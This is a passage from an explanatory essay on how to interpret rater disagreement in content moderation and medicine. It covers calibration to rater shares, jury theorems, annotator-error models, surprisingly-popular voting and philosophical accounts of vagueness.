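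At least one competition, the Learning with Disagreements shared task, ranks models by absolute error. Teams try to predict how raters will split, and in earlier years the organisers scored them with cross-entropy. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), they replaced it because Rizzi and colleagues had found in 2024 that it behaves counterintuitively. For two of their four datasets they now use Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute gaps between predicted and actual shares, so a team could improve its expected result on those datasets by exaggerating its predictions.

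However, the choice of score may not often change which model ranks best. Bisharat and colleagues measured total variation distance, Brier score and log score for five successive versions of their severity model, and all three gave the same ranking.

### Fitting a temperature to votes

Developers usually choose the temperature *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy against majority labels on items the model did not train on. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* why this leaves the model too confident about what raters will say.

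If a comment has a share of 0.7 and the model gives it 0.8, fitting to the majority label favors a lower temperature, because the best score is 1. The best score is 0.7 when fitting to the share, so the same comment then favors a higher temperature. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that majority labels lead to a lower temperature than rater shares do if the model's confidence already exceeds the raters' level of agreement.

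A simple case illustrates the size of the bias. Suppose every comment splits raters 70 to 30, and the model picks the majority side 80% of the time. Calibration to majority labels then requires a confidence of 0.8, but the next rater will agree with the model only 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62).

Tao and colleagues illustrate the bias with artificial data in three clusters. Raters all agree on the labels in the two outer clusters, but in the middle one 70% choose one label and 30% choose another. The researchers used majority labels both to train a small network and to choose its temperature. The chosen temperature, 0.62, made the network even more confident, and its ECE against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%. They also measured ECE against labels drawn at random from each point's rater distribution, repeating the draw 100 times and averaging the results. This ECE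 rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Most of the error came from the middle cluster, where a confidence close to 1 is about 30 percentage points too high.

They then tested two models on each of four benchmarks. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and ChaosNLI has 100 ratings per item. The other two, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, consist of images of skin lesions. Neither has a public record of how different doctors rated each image, so Tao and colleagues simulated nine dermatologists per image for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST. These two benchmarks are weaker evidence because a simulated doctor's chance of error depends only on the consensus diagnosis, not on how hard the image is. The table gives the ECE against raters, in percent, for one model on each benchmark.

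| Benchmark | No scaling | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from rater shares | Temperature from one random rating per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| ChaosNLI | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 |
| ISIC 2019 | 25.87 | 18.72 | 9.76 | 10.09 |
| DermaMNIST | 34.56 | 22.25 | 5.13 | 5.07 |

Unlike in the three-cluster example, temperature scaling with majority labels reduced the error on every benchmark, because the models started out far too confident. But it left them still overconfident. On CIFAR-10H, fitting to majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03, while fitting to the rater shares gave 3.18. When Tao and colleagues fitted a much more flexible correction to majority labels, it did slightly worse than temperature scaling (4.46% on CIFAR-10H), so the problem was the majority labels rather than the simplicity of the method.

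The choice of target matters more for some datasets than for others. For the Instagram comments, Bisharat and colleagues measured squared error against the rater shares. A temperature fitted to majority labels reduced the error from 0.294 to 0.182, half of the possible reduction given a noise floor of 0.069. A 12-parameter correction fitted to the rater shares reduced it to 0.144, and also training the model on soft labels reduced it to 0.137.

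The last column of the table shows that a single rating per item worked about as well as the full shares, which helps developers with small budgets. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that, on average, the penalty against one random vote equals the penalty against the share. One vote is a poor estimate of an item's share, but temperature scaling uses thousands of votes to estimate a single number, so most of the noise cancels. On CIFAR-10H, temperatures based on single votes averaged 3.17 and varied by only about 0.04. Bisharat and colleagues likewise got the same squared error, 0.146, whether they fitted their 12-parameter correction to one label per comment or to all five. The vote does have to come from a random rater, because a majority label, though it looks identical in a data file, records the raters' most common answer rather than one rater's answer.

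Training a whole network takes more than one fixed vote per item. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained image classifiers on labels drawn at random from each image's votes. When they drew new labels for every pass through the data, the classifiers did as well as ones trained on soft labels, with a log score of 0.50. When they kept the same labels for 5, 10 or 50 passes, the score worsened to 0.55, 0.61 and 0.67, probably because a large network can memorise the particular votes it is trained on.

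Temperature scaling also cannot identify which comments divide people, because it applies the same *T* to all of them. In Kohli's experiment, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was 0.49 both before and after temperature scaling. Training on soft labels raised it to 0.64. The match to the rater shares stopped improving much after about 10 ratings per item, while this correlation needed 20 to 50.

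Tao and colleagues call the randomly drawn rating the "true label", which could mislead someone looking at the skin images. If a score of 0.7 for melanoma matches the votes of dermatologists, it is the probability that the next dermatologist will say melanoma, but the patient wants to know the probability of having it. Vote shares would give that probability only if they were calibrated to the correct answer. In an example from *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), among questions where the votes split 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent across four possible answers, the leading answer would have to be correct exactly 60% of the time.

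Matching the votes can even make a model less calibrated to the truth. Hanada and Futami took a model that sorts photographs into animals and vehicles and adjusted its scores to match the average of three human labels per image. Its ECE against the votes fell from 2.8% to 0.45%, but its ECE against the dataset's original labels rose.

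## When raters disagree about a fact

Some disagreements between raters have a right answer. On some forums, "tourists" is a code word for immigrants. Suppose a commenter complains about "too many tourists" in the neighbourhood, and seven of ten raters think they were using the code. The commenter either was or wasn't, so some of the raters are wrong. The same is true if seven of ten dermatologists call a mole malignant and a biopsy could show whether it is. In both cases, the moderator or patient wants the standard-met probability, which here is the chance that the seven are right.

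### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting the seven in 1785. His jury theorem makes two assumptions:

1. Every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than 1/2.
2. Whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are.

The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three raters and 92% of the time with eleven.

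The theorem describes how often majorities will be right before anyone has voted. But the moderator already has a vote of seven to three and needs to reason back from it to the truth. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, does this with Bayes' rule. If a rater is right 70% of the time whatever the truth is, they say yes to 70% of real code words and to 30% of innocent uses. Each yes therefore multiplies the odds that the word is code by 7/3, and each no multiplies them by 3/7. Three of the yeses cancel the three noes, which leaves a factor of

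(7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6

In general, if *m* is the lead of the yeses over the noes,

odds after the vote = odds before the vote × [*p*/(1 − *p*)]ᵐ

A moderator who thought the two readings equally likely beforehand should now give the code-word reading a probability of 0.97 (29.6/30.6). But if only 8% of comments like this one use the code, the same as the rate of toxic comments in Civil Comments, the odds rise from 8:92 to about 2.6:1, a probability of 0.72. This is close to the rater share of 0.7 by coincidence, since six yes votes would give 0.32 and eight would give 0.93.

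### The lead and the share

The formula depends on the majority's lead in votes, not on its share of them. List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The larger jury's verdict is better evidence because its lead is 14 rather than 12, even though barely half of its members agreed.

But a vote of 507 to 493 would be extremely unlikely if every voter were right 70% of the time. It suggests that the question was hard and the voters were barely better than chance. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, therefore also use the vote as evidence of the voters' accuracy. They start by treating every accuracy between 50% and 100% as equally likely. The table gives the probability that the majority is right under each approach, starting from even odds.

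| Vote | Lead | Accuracy known to be 70% | Accuracy unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 3 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 12 to 0 | 12 | 0.99996 | 0.9999 |
| 56 to 44 | 12 | 0.99996 | 0.88 |
| 507 to 493 | 14 | 0.99999 | 0.67 |

When the raters' accuracy is unknown, twelve raters who all agree are much better evidence than a narrow majority of a thousand. If raters are better than chance on a question, the true answer is the one most of the population would give. So after a vote of seven to three, the probability that the majority answer is true, 0.89, is exactly the probability that a uniform prior gave for most of the population choosing that answer.

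The formula with a single accuracy *p* also assumes that raters recognise real code words as well as they recognise innocent uses. List shows that if they don't, the lead is no longer enough to determine the probability. Romeijn and Atkinson let the two accuracies differ but assume that both are above 50%. Accuracy on real code words could easily be lower, because people who have never come across the code can't spot it. Suppose 40% of raters recognise the code when it is there, and 5% see it where it isn't. Each yes then multiplies the odds by 8 (0.40/0.05), but each no only multiplies them by 0.63 (0.60/0.95). If four raters out of ten say yes, the odds go up by a factor of 260. Even from a base rate of 8%, the probability that the word is code is then 0.96, while the rater share is 0.4 and the majority label is "harmless".

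If each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority label less likely to be right. Schoenebeck and Tao point out in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* that this is the converse of Condorcet's theorem, and that the chance of a correct majority falls towards zero as the group grows.

### Shared influences

Raters who never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several things that can influence all the votes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and even heat or noise in the room. If ten raters all see the comment about tourists without the thread around it and one of them gets it wrong, the others probably do too.

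Votes with common causes contain less information than the same number of independent votes. A crude correction is to count every four votes of lead as one independent vote. If raters are right 70% of the time, a vote of seven to three then multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 7/3 instead of 29.6. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.97. The table uses the same correction and rater accuracy for other votes.

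| Yes votes out of ten | Independent, even odds | Independent, 8% base rate | Shared influences, even odds | Shared influences, 8% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.89 | 0.42 |

With shared influences and even odds, the probability happens to stay close to the rater share for five to eight votes. So a share can roughly match the probability of a fact, but here the match depends on having ten raters with 70% accuracy, errors that overlap by this particular amount, and a code that half the comments use. Under other assumptions, the same seven votes can give a probability of 0.17 or 0.97.

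Raters' votes might be independent if we consider only comments that share the same influences, such as the same missing context, but Condorcet's theorem still wouldn't guarantee that a large majority is right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the shared influence is misleading in some of these groups, and most raters are wrong. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of comments and 30% of the time on the rest. A single rater is right 70% of the time overall. A huge panel would get nearly all the ordinary comments right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy would level off at 80%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a revised theorem along these lines, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

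### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

All of these calculations need to know how accurate the raters are. A developer with an answer key could simply count each rater's mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without one. They were interested in patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their method goes roughly like this:

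1. Guess the probability of each label for each item, for instance by using the rater share.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and estimate how common each label is and how often each rater confuses one label with another.
3. Put these rates into Bayes' rule to get a new probability for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This works because a rater who usually agrees with the other raters' combined answers is probably accurate, and accurate raters should count for more when the answers are combined. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure" in reaching the estimates.

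Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which the method overrules the majority. The true label is yes for 20% of items, and the three raters have these habits:

| | Says yes when the truth is yes | Says yes when the truth is no | Vote on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | yes |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | yes |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | no |

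The probability that the truth is yes and the raters vote this way is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The probability that the truth is no and they vote this way is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The chance of a true yes is therefore 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 0.11, although two of the three raters said yes. The low base rate only partly explains this. Starting from even odds, the chance would still be only 0.34, because the third rater, who said no, is the most reliable. A rater who says yes 90% of the time, whatever the truth, would have no effect on the result.

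Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowd workers' judgments of which sense a word has in a sentence, with up to 25 workers per sentence. The model assigned very high probabilities to most of the labels it inferred, even for words that trained annotators had often disagreed about. But those probabilities come from the model itself, so they are only as reliable as its assumptions.

The model assumes that every item has exactly one true label, that raters make mistakes independently given that label, and that a rater's error rates are the same for every item with that label. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) examines what happens to this kind of model when mistakes are not independent. If two tests tend to be wrong together, the model can count their agreement as evidence of accuracy, which makes their estimated error rates too low and an independent third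 test's too high. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) adds that methods descended from Dawid and Skene's often need a lot of data and fail when workers' error rates change from task to task.

The method also can't detect when most raters are wrong most of the time. For a yes/no question, the model fits the votes equally well if you reverse every estimated label and treat the accurate raters as inaccurate and the inaccurate ones as accurate. To choose between these two explanations, developers have to assume that raters mostly beat chance. If the raters disagree about values rather than facts, the method will still estimate a true label and count the votes against it as errors.

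### Averaging probabilities

A developer could instead ask raters how likely they think it is that the word is code, and average their answers. But the average can be miscalibrated even if each rater is well calibrated. Suppose half of the comments use the code, and one rater checks the commenter's username while another checks their earlier posts. Each clue independently points the right way 70% of the time, so each rater reports either 0.7 or 0.3, and both are perfectly calibrated. When both report 0.7, the average is also 0.7. But because the clues are independent, the combined odds are (7/3)², or 49 to 9, and the word is code 84% of the time.

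Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if at least two of them have nonzero weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities stay too far from 0 and 1.

For two forecasts, the proof takes only a few lines. If a forecast *X* is calibrated, and *Y* is again 1 or 0 depending on whether the event happens, then E[*XY*] = E[*X*²]. Now let *M* be the average of two calibrated forecasts *X*₁ and *X*₂, with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. Some algebra gives

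E[*MY*] − E[*M*²] = *w*(1 − *w*) E[(*X*₁ − *X*₂)²]

*M* is calibrated only if the left side is zero, but the right side is positive unless the two forecasts always agree.

If both raters had checked the same clue, they would always have agreed, and their average of 0.7 would have been correct. Someone who sees only two reports of 0.7 can't tell whether the probability is 0.7 or 0.84 without knowing whether the raters had the same evidence.

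The theorem doesn't directly apply to an ordinary rater share, because a share averages votes instead of probabilities. If we read a yes vote as a forecast, it is a probability of 1, which is calibrated only if the rater is never wrong when saying yes. Two raters whose yes and no votes were all calibrated would never disagree. For real forecasts, Ranjan and Gneiting adjust the average with a curve from the beta family. Developers would need past cases with known outcomes to fit that curve.

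### When most people are wrong

None of this helps when most raters share a misconception. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting answers by confidence did not fix the result, because those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no.

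Prelec and colleagues propose also asking people what percentage of others will say yes. Their method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer. People who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected nearly everyone to agree. People who said no expected to be in the minority, presumably because they knew about Harrisburg and realised that most others didn't. The average prediction for yes was therefore higher than the actual yes vote, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

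To explain why this should work in general, Prelec and colleagues imagine ideal voters who know how people would vote if Philadelphia were the capital and if it weren't, but not which is the case. Their predictions of the vote fall between those two figures. The actual vote for the correct answer is the higher of the two, so it exceeds the average prediction. The table shows this example next to a question that most people get right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The numbers come from a made-up model, not the survey.

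| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes before voting | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if yes is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if no is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual share voting yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Yes voters' confidence in yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| No voters' confidence in no | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes voters' prediction of the yes share | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| No voters' prediction of the yes share | 5/7 | 1/4 |
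| Average prediction of the yes share | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidences but opposite answers, so no formula based only on those could get both right. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that any such pattern of votes and confidences is compatible with any of the answers being correct. This is a serious problem for treating a rater share as the probability of a fact. The calculation that turned seven votes out of ten into 0.97 avoided this problem only by assuming that the raters were right 70% of the time.

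With enough ideal voters, the surprisingly popular answer is always the best one given their evidence. Prelec and colleagues tested the method by asking people 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall and 48% fewer on state capitals. On the 290 questions that also asked for confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

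Majorities were unusually likely to be wrong on these questions. Every question about capitals named the state's most populous city, which people often mistake for the capital. For the general knowledge quiz, the researchers chose questions so that the majority in a pilot had been wrong on about half of them. Even so, the method made only 14% fewer errors on that quiz. People there mostly predicted a nearly even split, so their predictions were unlikely to overturn the majority.

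Hosseini and colleagues extended the idea to ranking four items, such as movies or artworks, in an experiment with 720 participants. Combining votes and predictions did significantly better than conventional voting rules, even when neither the votes nor the predictions were better than random guesses.

The artworks in the original study show how a shared belief can mislead a majority. Most people assume that an unfamiliar painting is unlikely to be worth more than $30,000. That is reasonable for one person, but a vote counts the same assumption once for every voter. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, while a majority vote of professionals was right only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

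Developers could ask raters of coded language to predict each other's votes too. Raters who know a code word probably also know that most people don't. But the method would give developers an answer rather than a probability, and it would fail if no rater knew the word.

### Medical panels

Medicine seems like a good place to check how often seven doctors in ten are right when they agree, but it depends on what researchers use as the truth. The skin lesions in Prelec and colleagues' study had all been biopsied, so the researchers could check the votes against the results. Twenty-five dermatologists, in groups of 12 and 13, judged photographs of the lesions. The surprisingly popular method agreed with the biopsies better than majority vote did, after correction for chance agreement.

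We could not tell even from these data how probable cancer is when the share is 0.7 in a clinic. Each group saw 60 photographs, and either a third or two-thirds of the lesions were malignant. If malignant lesions are rarer among a clinic's patients, the same share would imply a lower probability of cancer.

A biopsy also needs someone to interpret it. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists examined microscope images of 792 suspicious lesions. All eight agreed on only 53.5% of the lesions, and on 10 of the 73 that the panel classified as non-invasive melanoma. The study took the panel's majority as the truth, and the most experienced pathologist decided when fewer than five experts agreed. Any majority of five or more is therefore right by definition, so the data can't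 show whether a bigger majority is more reliable.

*Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also used expert consensus as the standard. Users of a phone app looked for signs of fluid in lung ultrasound clips, and the researchers compared the crowd's majority label with that of six experts. The crowd matched the experts' consensus on 87.9% of 198 clips, compared with 85.0% for the average expert. But each expert had helped to create that consensus, and when the researchers left out an expert's own vote, the average expert's score fell to 80.8%, against 87.4% for the crowd.

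This is good evidence that a crowd can predict what a panel of experts will say, but weaker evidence that the crowd is right about the patients' lungs. The app trained its users on clips that the same experts had labelled, so the crowd could have learned any mistake the experts shared.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Combining Decisions of Multiple Experts*, Mavandadi, Feng and colleagues (2012) had nine malaria experts label more than 8,000 images of red blood cells, with no true labels to compare against. Of the images that experts labelled as infected, only 64% got that label from a majority. The researchers combined the labels with a method like Dawid and Skene's. They tested it on simulated experts whose answers came from the same kind of model that the method assumes, so the test couldn't show what happens when real experts make the same mistakes.

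None of these studies plots the share of doctors who gave a diagnosis against how often that diagnosis was correct. Prelec and colleagues report a similar comparison, but only for simulated voters. Majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time, while majorities of 55% were hardly better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that the match at 90% depends on how they generated their questions.

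A rater share is evidence for a fact whenever raters are more likely to say yes if the fact is true than if it is false. To turn the share into a probability, a developer also needs the base rate, the raters' error rates and a rough idea of how often they make the same mistakes. A developer can avoid guessing these most directly by taking a random sample of comments in which seven out of ten raters saw a code word and checking whether each one really uses the code, perhaps by reading the commenter's other posts. If 40 out of 100 do, a share of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 0.4 for those raters and that site.

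## When raters disagree about values or about what a word means

Raters can know every relevant fact about a comment and still split. Suppose researchers tell all of a site's readers who wrote each of the following comments, to whom and with what intention, and then ask for a vote:

1. A gay man greets his friends with a slur that many gay people have reclaimed. Of all readers, 60% call it offensive, but only 20% of gay readers do.
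2. Someone posts a photo of a burnt cake, and a stranger replies "Well done, genius". Everyone knows this is sarcastic, and 50% call it insulting.
3. A comment says that teachers should beat pupils who misbehave. Today 90% call it harmful, but seventy years ago only 10% would have.

The next-rater probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. Whether there is also a probability that a comment meets the standard depends on what makes it true that the comment is offensive, insulting or harmful. Philosophers have given several incompatible answers, and the share of raters who agree plays a different role in each.

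### Borel and Black

"Insulting" is vague, meaning it has borderline cases. "Heap" is also vague, and it is the subject of an ancient puzzle called the sorites paradox. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else. Repeating that step often enough leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

The mathematician Émile Borel discussed the paradox of the heap in 1907. He thought that questions about what counts as a heap are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer" (Égré, 2026, *Vagueness*). He replaced the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve, on which the share of people who would say "heap" rises with the number of grains.

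Égré draws such a curve for "tall". Suppose each speaker has a personal threshold for calling a man tall, and the thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that a random speaker calls a man of height *x* tall is the chance that the speaker's threshold is below *x*:

P("tall" | *x*) = Φ((*x* − 180)/5)

Here Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. The formula gives 16% at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm, and it reaches 70% at about 182.6 cm. That 70% is a next-rater probability, and every rater can still be certain of their own answer, since they all know the man's height and each applies their own threshold.

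The philosopher Max Black used a similar idea in *Vagueness* (1937). He measured how consistently speakers apply a word to an object by dividing the number of judgments that it applies by the number that it doesn't, as the total number of judgments grows. Seven yeses and three noes give about 2.3. Plotting this ratio for a series of objects produces a "consistency profile", which is steep for a precise word and gentle for a vague one. Black noted that one could interpret the figure as the probability that the word applies, but he didn't rely on this.

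Borel took his curve from the theory of measurement errors. When surveyors measure a field many times, their readings scatter around its true length. If speakers' uses of "heap" scatter in the same way, the centre of the scatter could look like the true boundary. According to *Borel on the Heap* (Barberousse and Egré, 2014), Borel instead used the fluctuations to argue against a sharp boundary. Barberousse and Egré consider the link between his model of imprecise measurement and the idea of indeterminate meaning problematic.

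"Insulting" is also harder to model than "tall" because it has no single scale. Égré points out that speakers can differ over which features matter and how to weigh them, as well as over thresholds. One reader of "Well done, genius" may care most about the stranger's intention to mock, and another about how mild the words are.

On a purely statistical account, the slur has a probability of 0.6 for a random reader and 0.2 for a random gay reader, and the comment about beating pupils went from 0.1 to 0.9. All four numbers are correct, but none of them is the probability that the comment is offensive or harmful. The best defence of the account is that there is nothing more to know. Someone who knows how many grains are in a pile, and how many people would call it a heap, seems to know everything about whether it is one. This defence is harder to accept when the disagreement is about beating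 children.

### A hidden boundary

Epistemicists think there is a smallest number of grains that makes a heap, but we don't know what it is. They argue that if there were no such number, removing one grain from a heap would always leave a heap, and so a single grain would be a heap. But a single grain isn't a heap, so there must be a smallest number. Timothy Williamson gave the best-known defence of this view in 1994.

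Williamson also explains why we can't find the boundary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes his view, the boundary depends on the ways many different speakers use the word, and this dependence is as unpredictable as long-term weather. If a comment is only just insulting, someone who calls it insulting is right by luck, and so doesn't know that it is insulting.

If epistemicism is true, "Well done, genius" either is insulting or isn't, and there is still a probability that it is, even after everyone has voted. The share of raters who call it insulting is evidence about where the boundary of "insulting" lies. But Williamson offers no formula for getting from the share to the boundary, so a 50% share need not mean a 50% chance that the comment is insulting.

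Benovsky (2011), in *Vagueness*, proposes that the meaning of a vague word is the average of everyone's uses of it, much as two farmers with no record of the border between their fields might agree on the middle of the disputed strip. On this view, we don't know where the boundary is because nobody has calculated it. In the example of "tall", the average threshold is 180 cm, so a man of 182.6 cm is tall, although 30% of speakers deny it. Someone who knew how every speaker uses the word should therefore give "he is tall" a probability of 1, which equals the majority probability, not the share of speakers who agree.

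Using the average threshold can give a different answer from following the majority, though. Suppose nine speakers in ten put the threshold for "insulting" at 2 on a ten-point scale of nastiness, and one puts it at 10. The average is 2.8. By that threshold, a comment at 2.5 would not be insulting, even though nine in ten speakers say it is.

Benovsky discusses the objection that any such rule is arbitrary, because the boundary could be at 67% instead of 50%. He concedes some arbitrariness but argues that everyone who thinks use determines meaning has the same problem, because they all have to decide which uses count. People who live in the Himalayas might count for more when the word is "Everest". By the same reasoning, gay speakers might count for more when the word is a slur they have reclaimed, in which case the greeting may well not be offensive, despite the 60% share.

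The comment about beating is a harder case for Benovsky. If average use determines what "harmful" means, the comment may not have been harmful seventy years ago, in the sense the word had then. An epistemicist could reply that people then had the same concept of harm as we do and applied it badly, but then something besides average use must determine what harm is.

Critics find it hard to believe that a hidden boundary exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hartry Field's view that a rational person can't fear having just passed the threshold into being old, which suggests we know there is no such threshold. An epistemicist can reply that someone who bets each day that it isn't the threshold must lose one of the bets, or they would never become old. But this reply assumes that every bet has a winner, which the critics deny.

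Experiments have not settled the matter either. In 1999, Bonini and colleagues asked one group of Italians for the smallest height that makes it true to call a man tall, and another group for the greatest height that makes it false. The average answers were 179.6 cm and 164.1 cm. The researchers found a similar gap for "at least of average height", which has a sharp boundary that most people don't know. They concluded that people treat vague words as if they had unknown boundaries too.

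Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, found two faults in these questions. Asking for "the smallest height" presupposes that there is one. The wording also let people give overly cautious answers, because someone who thinks 170 cm is tall enough can truthfully write that a man is tall if he is at least 180 cm. They tested the original and reworded questions on 713 students in Canada. The reworded questions gave very different results, which did not support the earlier conclusion. Some students left the questions blank or complained that they were absurd. Raters may also find it absurd to have to call a borderline comment "toxic" or "not toxic", but we can't tell this from their labels.

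Supervaluationists accept many boundaries for a vague word. Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, illustrate this with three acceptable cut-offs for "tall": 177, 180 and 182 cm. A man of 185 cm is tall on all three, so it is true that he is tall. A man of 179 cm is tall on only one, so it is neither true nor false that he is tall. If "Well done, genius" is insulting on some acceptable boundaries but not others, it is likewise neither true nor false that it is insulting. Someone who knew this could give both "it is insulting" and "it is not insulting" a probability of 0.

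Some people seem to reason like this. *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences* (Cremers and Kalvelyte, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which most participants gave "*x* is big" and "*x* is not big" probabilities that added up to 1. But about a quarter gave borderline cases probabilities that added up to less than 1.

If every rater uses an acceptable boundary for "harmful", a supervaluationist could treat the share as a measure of how many of the acceptable boundaries a comment exceeds. But if the 10% who disagree are using the word in an unacceptable way, it can be simply true that a comment is harmful even though only 90% of raters say so. The 20% of gay readers who object to the greeting could likewise be using the word in an unacceptable way. Awkwardly, the theory makes it true that some number of grains is the smallest that forms a heap, but not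 true of any particular number. Its defenders can answer that this lets them keep the theorems of ordinary logic without inventing a fact that nobody could discover.

### Half true

A rater share of 0.5 could also be a degree of truth. In fuzzy logic, a statement can have any value from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Under the usual rules, the value of "not *A*" is 1 minus the value of *A*, and the value of "*A* and *B*" is the lower of their two values. If "it is insulting" is half true, then "it is not insulting" is also half true, and so is "it is insulting and not insulting".

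If people vote consistently, rater shares don't combine the way truth values do in fuzzy logic. When half say a comment is insulting and the other half say it isn't, nobody has said both. The share for "insulting and not insulting" should therefore be 0, but fuzzy logic gives 0.5.

Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary speakers would reject such borderline contradictions. Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, showed 149 students seven pairs of a circle and a square, ranging from as far apart as the slide allowed to touching. Each student rated one of four sentences, including "The circle both is and isn't near the square", for every pair on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

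Only 14 students chose 1 throughout. About half (76) agreed more with the contradiction for the middle pairs than for those at the ends. Students peaked at different pairs, so the averages understate how strongly they agreed. Most of them gave at least one pair a 6 or 7, and 7 was the most common maximum, but the highest average for any pair was 4.1, close to the midpoint of the scale. If the ratings measure degrees of truth, that average seems to fit fuzzy logic, but most students rated the contradiction more than half true for at least one pair.

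The students might have used "near" in two senses, and so not contradicted themselves. Ripley argues that this can't easily explain agreement with "both is and isn't near", where the word occurs only once. He has defended a logic in which borderline statements are both true and false, which would make the contradiction true.

*Pragmatic Interpretations of Vague Expressions* (Cobreros, Egré and colleagues, 2014) discusses a different explanation, in which vague words have a strict meaning and a tolerant one, and listeners use the strict meaning when they can. Strictly, nobody is both tall and not tall, so listeners switch to the tolerant meaning, under which a man of middling height is both. This could also explain a pattern described in the abstract of a talk at AAP (2026), a philosophy conference. Speakers are fairly willing to call a borderline man "both tall and not tall", but they resist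 calling him either "tall" or "not tall". Ordinary probabilities can't match that pattern, because two claims can never be more likely to be true together than either is alone.

Other evidence favours probabilities. Cremers and Kalvelyte recruited 295 people to rate on sliders how well a word like "tall" applied to each of eight items, and then to judge sentences about several items at once. If someone rates one student's tallness at 0.8 and another's at 0.6, the minimum rule predicts 0.6 for "both are tall". Multiplying the ratings predicts 0.48, and adding them and subtracting 1 predicts 0.4. The minimum rule fitted the answers best.

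However, as Cremers and Kalvelyte prove, an epistemicist would make the same prediction. If both students face the same unknown boundary, they both exceed it exactly when the shorter one does, so the probability that both are tall is also the lower of the two numbers. To tell the theories apart, researchers need other sentences. Suppose "Well done, genius" has a value of 0.50 and everyone agrees that a second comment is slightly milder, with a value of 0.45:

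| Statement | Degree of truth (minimum rule) | Probability with one unknown boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Both are insulting | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The harsher one is insulting and the milder one isn't | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| The milder one is insulting and the harsher one isn't | 0.45 | 0 |
| The harsher one is both insulting and not insulting | 0.50 | 0 |

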